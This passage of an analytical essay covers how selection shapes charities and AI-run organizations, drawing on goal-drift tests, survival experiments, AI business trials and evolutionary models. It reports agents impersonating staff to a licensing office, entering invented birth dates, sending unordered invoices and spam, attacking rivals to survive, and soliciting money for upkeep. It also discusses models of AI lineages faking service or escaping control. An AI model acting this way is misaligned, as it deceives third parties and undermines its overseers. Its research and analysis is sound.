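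Cost is one obstacle to the full experiment. Testing eleven levels of targeting accuracy and three levels of new money, with fifty runs of each combination, would take 1,650 runs before any controls, compared with 30 in the whole arithmetic study. A researcher could cover the full range with simple formulas and use AI agents only near the turning point, where their unplanned behavior is most likely to change the result.

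## Judging organizations run by AI agents

AI agents already run small businesses with their own bank accounts and real customers. Selection among them, as among charities, requires variation, inheritance and differences in how often they survive or are copied. An agent that loses track of its instructions within a day doesn't meet the inheritance requirement, because the traits that attracted a funder may not last. Such an agent would also drift without competition, so it makes sense to start by checking how well a single agent keeps its goal.

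### One agent and its assigned goal

Arike and colleagues ran the first tests of goal drift in 2025, using agents that managed money for a fictional hedge fund. They gave each agent standing instructions either to maximize profit or to minimize emissions, and stocks that helped with one goal hurt the other. The agent then received news, market data and stakeholder messages that favored the goal it had not been assigned. Several models shifted toward that goal. The main cause seemed to be pattern-matching, in which a model continues the behavior already in its record.

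Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the task with newer models. They scored drift as

$$GD = 0.5-0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{right}}-B_{\text{wrong}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

where the first two amounts are the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal and in stocks that work against it. An agent with $80 of every $100 in the right stocks and $20 in the wrong ones scores 0.2. For an agent that invests its whole budget, the score is one minus its mission share.

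GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, drifted. All the other models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no drift or almost none over 30 steps. These models are now at least a year old, so keeping a goal under this kind of pressure is not a new ability. But the test did not include competition, because the messages urged agents to change course and an agent that did so gained no extra money, computing power or copies.

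### Drift inherited from a predecessor

Most of the same models did worse when they took over from a model that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave each one the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, then let it manage the fund for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. With their reasoning modes on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently pursued the right goal.

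In another version, agents had to cut emissions temporarily, notice when they had passed a set threshold, and go back to maximizing profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the first phase for 32 steps and the second for ten before a newer model took over. GPT-5.1 was the only successor that consistently reached a score of zero within ten steps. The others mostly invested each new quarter's money in profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental ones they already held. A charity that spent every new grant on tutors but never shrank its old fundraising office would have the same problem.

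An agent's past can also keep it pursuing an old goal after its instructions change. When the researchers changed the goal from profit to emissions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

AI agents can inherit drift through their records as well as their models. An operator who installs a better model but keeps the old one's notes may pass on the old model's drift, even if the new model would never drift by itself. If the operator copies those notes to ten new agents, all ten may inherit the drift.

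Clearer instructions help some models. GPT-5-mini kept to its goal perfectly only when the instructions explicitly required it to use the whole budget, including stocks it already owned. Testing in advance whether an agent follows instructions helps less. Qwen3-235B followed its standing instructions more often than most models when a user's message contradicted them, yet it readily inherited drift.

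Menon and colleagues also set up a hospital emergency room, where an inherited record had a quite different effect. The agent's assigned goal was to put insured patients first, while deaths and messages from the administration pressed it to put the sickest first. An agent that switches to putting the sickest first has drifted by the researchers' score, though most people would rather have it in charge. The score measures obedience to the instructions, and obedience is good for patients only if the instructions are good for them.

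### Survival against the task

An agent might also abandon its task because finishing it would kill the agent. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents on a grid where they used up energy and died when it ran out. They could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions described these actions but didn't tell the agents to survive.

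In the harshest test, two agents were next to each other with little energy and no way to get more. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and two Gemini models did so in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of its trials. Every figure is a multiple of one sixth, so each model probably had only six trials. When the prompt presented the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%, which suggests that the wording influenced the model at least as much as any drive to survive did.

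The researchers also told agents to fetch treasure. Almost every model always complied when the path was safe. When the path ran through lethal poison, three models that had always complied did so only a third of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still always complied, but they got only about half as far as they had on the safe path, presumably because the poison killed them. If no agent could reach the treasure alive, turning back did not reduce the chance of completing the task, so refusing is weak evidence that an agent puts survival above its work. A better test would be a task that the agent could complete only by shutting itself down, much as the polio charity could have closed once there was a vaccine.

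The grid doesn't show selection for survival either. Agents built on GPT-4o-mini reproduced and their numbers grew exponentially, but they all had the same model and instructions, so there were no inherited differences for selection to act on.

### Fifteen businesses, no profit

Trials in real businesses add customers and bills. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, launched a platform called Pion in September 2026. A person sets a business's strategy on the platform, and agents carry it out with access to email, a phone, a browser and bank accounts. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* that its projects were still losing money.

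In its December test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs left the strategy to the agents too. Each of three models started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and had 77 hours to make as much profit as it could. Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) reports that the rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. The product also had to be something customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

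| Model | Sales | Revenue | Loss per business | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $18 to $254 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $95 to $503 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $130 to $311 | $256 |

Astra came first without selling anything. It spent little on advertising, turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly, and calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Andon Labs thought this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. But it was correct over the 77 hours, because a business that did nothing would have beaten all 15.

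Which model's businesses would be favored therefore depends on the measure used. If the businesses kept the money they had left, Astra's share of the total would rise from a third to 37%. A funder who rewarded revenue would favor Claude's businesses, especially Same Day Funeral Programs, which had the highest revenue ($338) but also the largest loss. Neither measure reflects whether customers were well served.

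Much of the variation between these businesses may not carry over to new businesses run by the same model. The choice of model accounts for about 29% of the variation in the losses that Andon Labs lists, and differences this large have a 12% probability of arising by chance, according to a standard test. The rest comes from differences among businesses run by the same model, such as what they sold and how much they advertised. Without the funeral business, Claude's average loss would have been $128. An operator who copied Claude because one of its businesses sold well might get another funeral business. Copying the successful business's website, instructions and records would preserve more of what worked, but the copies would compete for the same customers.

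The losses may not last long. Every sale came through Google Ads, and 1.7% of people who clicked on Claude's ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in roughly $1,640, nearly enough to cover the $1,711 that Claude's businesses spent. This estimate leaves out any extra cost of serving more customers and the cost of computing power, which Andon Labs did not publish.

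Established businesses seem to do better than new ones. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that the company's first vending business was doing so well after six months that it had become "a bit boring." Petersson has an interest in saying so, but an office vending machine also has a steady supply of customers. Results are better still in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending business, an earlier version of Astra finished with about $15,500 on average.

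### Conduct that customers don't see

None of these businesses had a mission apart from profit, so they can't show growth displacing a mission. They do show what agents will do for money, and which of those actions a paying customer would notice. Faisal reports that Neon promised customers things it did not yet have, which they could complain about if it failed to deliver, and twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, which they would never see. Claude refused to give a false birth date.

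PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes the same contrast between what customers can and can't see, at a Stockholm café run by an AI agent named Mona. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. The baristas put its odder purchases, including 6,000 napkins, on a shelf where customers could see them. Mona also impersonated Andon Labs employees in emails to the alcohol licensing department, which customers would not discover by buying coffee. The café's income could therefore depend on the quality of its service without giving Mona a reason to stop impersonating people.

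Agents behaved much worse in a test with fewer rules. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven models $300 each, a computer and 72 hours, and told them to make as much money as they could. The agents sent 2,797 emails in total, and their only income was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Grok collected job seekers' addresses from a public hiring forum and advertised a résumé service to them, contacting one person about three times a day. Qwen 3.8 offered to check strangers' software for faults. When its email provider limited its messages, it sent 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work nobody had ordered, because the payment company would still deliver them.

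Qwen had considered whether sending an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and decided it was "a legitimate sales action." Bottleneck Labs stopped it after people complained about the spam, and canceled the invoices. If one recipient had mistakenly paid an invoice of the average amount, $247, Qwen would have earned more than the other six agents combined, and a funder who looked only at revenue would have picked it as the winner. The emails, by contrast, annoyed many people and sold nothing, so selection on revenue would not have favored them.

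This conduct isn't objective drift, because making money was the assigned goal. The models and conditions differed from those in the Andon Labs test, so the comparison can't show how much the ban on unsolicited messages achieved. But instructions to raise as much as possible for a charity would leave the same gap, and the charity's donors would have less protection than Andon Labs' customers, who could ask for a refund if nothing arrived.

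Some agents already ask the public for money to stay in operation. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes more than a dozen emails that agents on a platform called iLands sent to the magazine Futurism over six weeks. Most offered articles or odd services such as naming a street. One agent, Yun, whose profile picture looked like a child, wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20, and that every action used up part of its token budget, "which makes looking for work a survival mechanic for me."

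These appeals are only for the agents' upkeep, not for a mission. If the budget works as Yun described, agents that attract money run longer, which is one of the conditions for selection. But the only evidence that the budget works this way is a message meant to raise money, and Yun's service had received no orders in 26 days. Such appeals would spread only if they raised money and somebody copied the agents that sent them.

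### What is copied, by whom and on what measure

In most of these trials, people made the copies before any results came in.

| Trial | What carries over | Who decides | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Labs, 15 businesses | Each model runs five businesses, and none starts from another's results | Andon Labs | None during the trial, then a ranking by average profit |
| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents | Nothing passes between agents | Bottleneck Labs | None, but it stopped two agents over their conduct |
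| Anthropic's office shop | The shop continues with a new model and setup | Anthropic and Andon Labs | How well they thought the shop was doing |
| iLands | Unknown | Users create the agents | Possibly money, if an agent stops when its budget runs out |

An operator can repair a failing organization instead of letting it close, as happened with the office shop Anthropic set up in its San Francisco lunchroom. An agent based on Anthropic's model Claude ran the shop. The agent lost money, at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. An ordinary shop might have closed, but Anthropic and Andon Labs upgraded the model and changed the setup. In the Price equation, with the shop as the unit, that change is adaptation rather than selection.

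These businesses also depend on their operators for computing power. The seven agents in the Bottleneck Labs test used about $2,800 worth, or $400 each, more than each one's starting balance. If they had paid for it themselves, most would probably have gone bankrupt within the three days. For now, an AI-run business survives if a company finds it worth supporting, and a research company may value a business that fails more than one that succeeds if it learns more from the failure.

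Selection among the underlying models is already stronger. Thousands of businesses choose which model to use, and developers can copy a popular one to meet demand. But a model that wins customers by writing good software will also end up running shops and charities, regardless of how it affects their missions. This is selection on a correlated trait, which also made agents' arithmetic worse in the market that charged them for tokens.

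### Breeding or evolution?

Biologists and philosophers have debated a broader version of this question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, warned there in 2026 that AI systems may soon be able to evolve in the Darwinian sense. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control.

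The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that human breeders still firmly control AI. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of the reply, he compares AI to domestic animals. Companies, regulators and customers mostly select for obedient and helpful systems, which makes AI the opposite of selfish. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code, selects which agents to build on largely by their scores on tests that people picked.

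Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had already objected that farmers breed animals for traits such as milk or fur, which hardly affect how easy the animals are to control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. That comparison seems weak for an agent that runs a business, because a chess program can only choose moves, while the agents in these trials could send invoices.

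They also objected that nobody controls all the copying. A developer may select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement, and markets for speed over safety. Boudry replies that selection by many people with different tastes is still breeding, as it was with medieval crops, and that their variety makes it less likely that all AI will develop in one dangerous direction. He adds that if people breed AI for bad ends, the harm comes from their intentions, not from blind evolution.

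This is a reasonable answer to the fear that AI will evolve a will to dominate, but objective drift can happen without one. Donors and investors are breeders in Boudry's sense, and they can select for growth without intending to. Having many different donors and investors offers little protection if most of them use the same measure, such as revenue. The arithmetic markets were also a breeder scenario, since researchers wrote every rule, yet one market still produced agents that were wrong 90% of the time.

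In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behavior, and tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that this carries some risk but notes that breeders have always worked this way, choosing dogs for centuries without knowing anything about genes. On drift, Müller and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a funder who judges an agent by its results also selects for whatever hidden conduct produced them, as the café and invoice examples suggest.

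The two sides also disagree about how close uncontrolled evolution is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, or broke into other computers to do so. They accept that this is not yet a result of evolution, but think the stakes justify acting before the danger is certain. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, as with opposition to nuclear power. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, but no catastrophe. Yet he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

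Boudry's description fits the AI-run businesses in these trials, all of which needed a person to start them and pay for their computing power. Regulators would need a way to measure when that changes. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for a reproducible way to decide when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls. For AI-run organizations, one useful measure would be the fraction of computing costs that each organization pays from its own surplus. Another would be the fraction of new agents that start from the instructions or records of profitable ones without a person approving the choice. Both fractions were zero in the December test.

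## Whether growth must win in the long run

Most of the evidence so far covers periods from a few days to about 15 years. Selection can continue for much longer, and a difference in growth that barely matters over a decade may be decisive over a century. If serving the mission always slows growth, organizations that serve it should eventually control almost nothing. The arithmetic is hard to fault, but it doesn't cover an organization that grows first and serves the mission later.

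### Two funds with the same return

Suppose two funds each hold $100 million and exist to teach children to read. Both earn 5% a year. One spends 4% of its assets a year on teaching, a little at a time, and the other reinvests everything. The first fund grows at 1% a year and the second at 5%, so after *t* years the second is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{e^{0.05t}}{e^{0.01t}}=e^{0.04t}$$

| Years | Fund that spends | Fund that saves | Ratio | Spender's part of the total |
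|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | 1 | 50% |
| 50 | $165 million | $1.2 billion | 7.4 | 12% |
| 100 | $272 million | $14.8 billion | 55 | 1.8% |
| 200 | $739 million | $2.2 trillion | 2,981 | 0.03% |

The return cancels out, so a higher return for both funds would not change the ratio. At first the two funds together spend 2% of their combined assets a year on teaching. After 50 years they spend about 0.5%, although neither has changed its policy.

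The fund that spends still increases its teaching budget, from $4 million a year to $6.6 million after 50 years. If the saver had started with a hundredth of the spender's assets, it would have needed 115 years to catch up.

### Colonists and hobbyists

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) applies this reasoning to colonists spreading from star to star. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds" to found new ones. Nobody can enforce property rights in an unclaimed star, so whoever arrives first gets it. Colonies have different values, and each decides for itself.

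Suppose that each colony at the frontier left two successful daughter colonies. A colony that launched earlier, with fewer seeds, could then keep up its numbers while pulling ahead of the others, and its descendants would become the frontier. Colonies would keep giving up growth for speed until, on average, only one of the seeds each colony launched survived to found another. A colony that stayed to build something lasting would have fallen behind the frontier long before. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy fuel and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

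The race requires unclaimed territory. For charities, the closest parallel is a new group of donors who tend to stay with the first charity that signs them up. Hanson also left out property rights, coordination between colonies, and slower colonists with other aims who might follow the first wave. *Space races* adds that the number of generations matters, because selection has few opportunities to change colonists who travel very long distances in a few jumps.

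A later essay, *On Evolved Values*, extends the argument to altruism. Someone who builds a useful bridge helps everybody, but if doing so reduces the builder's reproduction relative to other people's, people with that tendency will become a shrinking share of the future population.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines people who have copied their minds into computers. Some of them buy in any mental skill that a specialist can supply more cheaply, and may end up with nothing conscious left. Others keep their whole minds and their hobbies, and the more efficient minds outcompete them. Bostrom presents this as a possibility, not a prediction, and argues that nobody has good grounds for confidence that evolution will preserve what people value.

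Bostrom also distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". A group may lose its resources and die out, or it may survive, perhaps with as many members as before, while its share of the total shrinks toward zero. The fund that spends is outcompeted only in the second sense. Bostrom would still call that a disaster if the winners used up resources that could have served a better purpose, but accepts that the winners could do good on balance by adding to the total. The saving fund may have profited without taking anything from the spending fund, whereas the fifth tutoring charity took its money from the other four.

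### Saving first and serving later

A fund that cares about the final result can copy the saver. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argues that natural selection favors patience rather than self-interest as such. People who want to shape the distant future will need resources to do it, whatever their goals, so they have the same reason as anyone else to acquire them now. People who care what happens in a thousand years should therefore end up with more influence than people who mainly want to enjoy themselves.

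This reply works against many organizations that seem devoted to growth. A director's large salary and fine office also use money that could have been reinvested. If they cost 3% of assets a year, a patient fund with the same return but without these expenses would be about 4.5 times larger after 50 years.

Keeping a mission can also slow growth far less than acting on it does. If a patient fund spends 0.01% of its assets a year on checking that its managers still intend to teach children, after 50 years it will be only 0.5% smaller than a fund that never checks. The handicap could be even smaller for interstellar colonists, since a probe that already carries vast amounts of data could also carry instructions for what to do once the race is over. If these instructions slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind over ten billion light-years.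 The expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race would end before this small handicap could compound into a large one.

Christiano concedes that history hasn't gone this way. Organizations that value expansion for its own sake expand readily, while those that see it as a means struggle to expand without compromising their aims. He attributes this to people planning poorly over long periods and being unable to pass on their values reliably. A foundation, for example, has to hire new staff, and its aims slowly move toward those of the people available to hire. AI systems that plan well and copy their goals exactly might avoid both problems, so the reply is more promising for AI-run organizations than for charities. But an exact copy of a model can still inherit drift from another agent's records, as happened in the fund-management tests.

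Christiano's argument is about the whole future of humanity. *Should we expect the future to be good* replies that too many unknown factors interact for anyone to assign a precise probability to a good outcome. It is easier to work out when waiting makes sense for a single fund.

### When waiting fails

Let *i* be the return on investment and *g* the yearly rise in the cost of doing a given amount of good. Let *d* be the yearly risk that the fund permanently abandons its mission. Then a dollar saved for *t* years does, on average,

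$$e^{(i-g-d)t}$$

times as much good as a dollar spent today. With a 5% return and no other changes, waiting 50 years multiplies the good by 12. If costs rise by 2% a year, the factor is 4.5. Adding a 2% yearly risk of losing the mission lowers it to 1.6, and with a 4% risk it is only 0.6, so the fund should have spent the money at once.

For some missions, waiting is no use. A seven-year-old who can't read needs a tutor this year, and a richer fund in 2076 can't make up for the schooling she missed. The formula also leaves out benefits that build up from early help, such as pupils who go on to teach others. The case for waiting is much stronger when a fund is saving for a problem that will arise later.

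The mission can also change during the delay. Bostrom notes that if agents occasionally abandon their original values for pure growth, those values will disappear unless an equal number of agents turn back. Error-checking can prevent random copying mistakes, but it does much less to prevent changes that come from learning, acquiring new abilities or working with others. Preventing all of those changes might require a society in which nothing new could happen.

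Published accounts also don't show outsiders whether a fund is being patient or has abandoned its mission. In both cases the fund spends nothing on children now and can say it will later. A donor who rewards patience by rewarding large reserves will therefore support both kinds of fund. Outsiders have the same problem with AI developers who argue that they must grow in order to make AI safe.

Finally, competition may never end. If the patient fund matches the saver for 50 years and then starts spending 4% a year, the saver is again 7.4 times larger by year 100. The gap doesn't matter if the mission needs a fixed amount of money, or if the larger fund leaves the smaller one alone. But a charity that must stay as large as its rivals to keep its donors can never safely start spending. Bostrom adds that powerful rivals might take a smaller group's property by force, or influence governments to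 pass laws that favor them.

### Rivals that want growth for its own sake

Even a rival that cared nothing for children would benefit from an agreement to limit the fundraising that only moves money between charities. In Hanson (2008), the fate of space colonization likewise depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

A rival whose methods conflict with the mission is harder to deal with. It may exaggerate its results, or save money by not checking whether its tutors are safe with children or whether its next director shares its aims. A charity devoted to children can't copy these methods without giving up part of its purpose, and patience won't help, because its disadvantage doesn't come from spending too early. It also can't easily strike a bargain with a rival that values growth in itself, since any limit on growth would deprive that rival of what it wants.

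Bostrom sees two remedies, preventing such rivals from arising or changing what makes an organization grow. Prevention alone seems hopeless because some people already have these preferences. The alternative is to tax behavior that crowds out what people value and subsidize behavior they want to keep.

Bostrom argues that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could restrain growth across humanity as a whole to protect what people value. If one country taxed growth for this purpose, countries that didn't would outgrow it. The country might even drop the policy in advance because it expected to fall behind.

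An authority strong enough to stop all harmful competition could also stop useful experiments, or come under the control of people with bad aims. A world of unrestrained growth may still have some value, since its winners would need knowledge and might need to cooperate. These are good reasons to prefer narrow rules to broad control. The problem is also much smaller for charities, because a national law against deceptive appeals covers every competitor that matters, as long as donors can't easily give to charities the law doesn't cover.

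### Rewards that reach the provider

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, work out when selection would preserve service that reduces growth. In their model, machines' dependence on people isn't enough to preserve it, although the writer Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that such dependence might lead machines to treat people kindly.

The model follows lineages of AI instances that share a policy, such as the members of a model family. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment. In each generation an instance either puts all its resources into making more copies or spends a fraction *c* of those resources on serving people. People can give an instance a reward *B*, measured as a fraction of what it normally produces. An instance that served gets the reward with probability *s*, and one that didn't serve gets it with probability 1 − *s*.

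At *s* = 0.5, people give at random. Lo and Zhao therefore also use *r* = 2*s* − 1, which is zero for random giving and 1 for perfect targeting. In normal times, serving adds *rB* to an instance's expected resources and costs *c*. If targeting is better than random and

$$rB \ge c$$

then selection favors lineages in which every instance serves. For example, if service costs 10% of resources and *s* is 0.8, *r* is 0.6 and the reward must be at least 17%. If *s* is only 0.6, the reward must be at least 50%.

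Benefits that everyone shares don't appear in this condition. Suppose service makes people so much richer that they give twice as much to every AI lineage. The lineages that served and the ones that did nothing both gain, but only the ones that served spent resources on serving. Similarly, a tutoring charity whose former pupils grow up to support all the city's charities has done a lot of good without improving its position relative to the others.

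### Help after a failure

Service can survive without any reward in normal times if people help after a disaster. Instances in a lineage share software and infrastructure, so one failure may disable them all. Suppose this happens with probability *p* in each generation, and people restore only the instances that served. A lineage in which a fraction *f* of instances serve then keeps an amount proportional to *f* after a failure and to 1 − *cf* in a normal generation. Its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm,

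$$p\ln f+(1-p)\ln(1-cf)$$

which is highest at *f* = *p*/*c*. If failures happen in 2% of generations and service costs 10%, selection favors a lineage in which 20% of instances serve. They act as insurance, because a lineage with none would disappear at the first failure.

Mistakes in targeting reduce the value of this insurance, and so does an ability to recover without people. Let *a* be a lineage's own capacity for recovery divided by the capacity that people provide. Lo and Zhao show that the fraction favored by selection becomes

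$$f^*=\frac{p}{c}-(1-p)\frac{1-s}{r}-(1-p)\frac{a}{r}$$

or zero if this is negative. The table gives the result for the same failure rate and cost.

| Chance that help goes to an instance that served | No self-sufficiency (*a* = 0) | *a* = 0.1 | *a* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even a lineage that depends entirely on people stops serving if *s* is below about 0.86. With perfect targeting, a lineage stops serving once its own capacity for recovery reaches about a fifth of what people provide. A similar calculation might apply to charities in a recession, if funders rescue the ones that served well. A charity with large reserves would have less reason to care what funders think.

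The numbers depend on instances acting independently, so that some serve while others don't. If a whole lineage acts as one, it can't hedge, and selection favors either full service or none. In this example, even perfect targeting would then fail once self-sufficiency exceeds about 0.6%. This seriously limits the result, because AI agents built on the same model often behave alike.

### How dependence disappears

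A lineage can also put resources into its own recovery. Selection entirely favors whichever yields more protection per unit of resources, service or self-recovery. When *s* is 0.95 and service takes 10% of resources, each unit put into service yields nine times the restoration that people can give one instance. If technology raises the yield of self-recovery slightly above that level, selection switches from service to self-reliance all at once.

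Growth can have the same effect without any new technology. If the number of instances doubles while people's total capacity to restore them stays fixed, each instance can expect half as much help, and *a* doubles. In the table, going from 0.1 to 0.2 with perfect targeting reduces service from 10% to almost nothing. The loss becomes permanent if the population can keep growing with no help at all, which requires

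$$p\ln h+(1-p)\ln m>0$$

where *m* is the number of copies an instance leaves in a normal generation and *h* the number it leaves after a failure without help. With 1.5 copies in normal times, 0.5 after a failure and a 5% failure rate, the population grows by an average of 42% per generation. If the left side is negative, the population can't grow without limit, and service may return when failures reduce its numbers.

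Even if selection favors some service, it may be too little to sustain people. Lo and Zhao add a human population that gains from service and suffers when AI uses its resources only for itself. They try 400,000 random combinations of costs, failure rates and other conditions. When AI can't recover alone and gets no reward in normal times, selection favors enough service to sustain people in 2.4% of the combinations. With a reward of 20%, the figure rises to 36%. Lo and Zhao chose the ranges for these conditions for illustration, so the figures aren't probabilities, but they suggest that a regular reward sustains service more dependably than a promise of rescue.

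### Who pays for the checking

All of this requires people who can tell which instances served, and checking takes time and money. Suppose service is worth $100 a year to someone who checks and $90 to someone who doesn't, and checking costs $15. The checker nets $85, so people who don't check do better. If service were worth only $80 to them, checking would pay. Lo and Zhao show that when everyone shares the benefit equally, selection eliminates checking, and service disappears too.

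Even when checkers keep some extra benefit, they may need enough other people to check too. Suppose a checker directs help correctly 95% of the time and everyone else gives at random. With the failure rate and cost in the table and no self-sufficiency, about 79% of people would have to check before selection favored any service. Below that level, checkers bear the cost and get nothing in return. Well above it, checking can sustain itself, because more checking leads to more service, which makes checking more worthwhile.

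Krasteva and Yildirim also found that too few donors choose to become informed. Lo and Zhao add that an existing habit of checking can decay. Their model is hard to take literally because it treats checking as an inherited trait and gives the more successful type more descendants. Donors can change their minds much faster than that, and a government can pay for evaluation out of taxes. But donors are still tempted to leave the checking to others.

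Severe punishment doesn't make up for poor checking. In another version of the model, evaluators make mistakes 10% of the time and honest service uses 10% of a lineage's resources. An AI lineage can also spend 15% on appearing to serve, or 20% on escaping control. Selection favors honest service if the penalty takes between about 12% and 56% of a lineage's growth. If the penalty is lower, ignoring people is the better strategy, and if it is higher, faking service is, because honest lineages lose so much growth to mistaken penalties.

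These outcomes can take a long time. In three simulations of what happens after people stop enforcing service, the population typically took 600 to 2,200 generations to get close to its final state. At three months to a year per generation, that is at least 150 years. The average fraction of instances that served stayed above 85% during the first 50 generations, but eventually settled between 20% and 48%. Good behavior soon after a rule ends is therefore weak evidence that it will last. Selection among AI-run organizations might take far less time, because instructions and memories can spread between agents much faster than developers train new models.

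### When rewards are uncertain

Growth in ordinary times is also a poor guide to survival when funders' demands change. A companion paper, *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), considers agents that must choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. In 80% of generations, only agents that choose the task leave copies, and in the other 20%, only agents that obey the rule do. Every agent in a lineage faces the same conditions at the same time.

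A single agent does best by always choosing the task, since this succeeds 80% of the time. But a lineage in which every agent does so dies out in the first generation that rewards conduct, and has only an 11% chance of lasting ten generations. If a fraction *f* choose the task, long-run growth depends on

$$0.8\ln f+0.2\ln(1-f)$$

which is highest when *f* is 0.8. Suppose each successful agent leaves two copies. A lineage that divides its agents 80 to 20 then grows by about 21% per generation, and one that divides them 95 to 5 grows by 5%. With a division of 99 to 1, it shrinks by 21%.

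Charities could face something similar if a scandal led donors to spend a year supporting only charities with good safeguards. A charity that had cut its safeguards to grow faster might outgrow the others until the scandal, then fail within the year. The exact fractions depend on the all-or-nothing rewards, and would change if charities that guessed wrong lost only part of their income.

Four fifths of the agents in the best-adapted lineage still break the rule, which is unacceptable if the rule protects children. Brennan and colleagues find that selection eliminates rule-breaking only where the environment never rewards it. Giving the rule a fixed weight against the task doesn't solve this, because a valuable enough task will outweigh it.

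Agents that learn from experience do better, since they come to match what people reward in each kind of situation. But if an agent later trains where only finishing the task counts, each round moves it back toward breaking the rule. A full reversal takes longer the more experience the agent has of people rewarding good conduct, though violations can begin well before then. An agent that forgets old experience has less protection. A built-in ban would hold regardless of later training, but that training also couldn't correct it if the people who wrote it had made a mistake.

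## Choosing funding rules that reward the mission

In the long run, organizations that serve the mission can keep up only if funders repay them for the growth they give up. The following rule is an illustration, in the same form as Lo and Zhao's threshold for AI lineages. Suppose that serving the mission costs an organization *c* of yearly growth, that funders add *B* to the growth of every organization they think is serving it, and that they judge each one correctly with probability *a*. Selection favors the mission if

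$$(2a-1)B>c$$

Giving at random has an accuracy of 50% on this scale. If *c* is 5% and *B* is 20%, accuracy must exceed 62.5% for organizations that serve the mission to grow faster than the others. At 70%, they grow by 9% a year on average (14% in rewards minus the 5% cost), and the others grow by 6%. At 60%, the figures are 7% and 8%, so organizations that serve the mission grow more slowly even though most of the rewards go to them.

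Either halving the cost of service or doubling the reward would lower the required accuracy to about 56%. But if *B* is 5% or less, even perfect accuracy isn't enough, so a small funder who checks carefully can't outweigh many donors who respond to appeals.

### Better evaluation

Evaluation improves accuracy most when it measures what changed for the people served. No Lean Season, a program of the charity Evidence Action, gave poor farm workers in Bangladesh interest-free loans so they could travel for work when jobs and food ran short at home. Small trials in 2008 and 2014 found that it increased migration and incomes, though one in 2013 did not. In 2017 GiveWell, an organization that recommends charities to donors, put the program on its list of top charities, and the foundation Good Ventures granted it $11.5 million.

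The program offered loans to 158,155 households that year, up from 16,268 the year before, so a funder who counted loans would have seen almost tenfold growth. But according to GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status*, a large randomized trial of that year's work found no effect on migration and no significant effect on income. The researchers' best guess was that staff with loan targets had concentrated on people who would have traveled anyway, much as contractors do under payment by results. Severe flooding may also have contributed.

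GiveWell halved its estimate of the program's cost-effectiveness and removed the program from the list in 2018. Evidence Action agreed and stopped raising money for it. In early 2019 Evidence Action ended its relationship with its local partner over allegations about improperly granted government licenses, and in June it closed the program. According to GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season*, finding a new partner would have cost too much given the disappointing trial.

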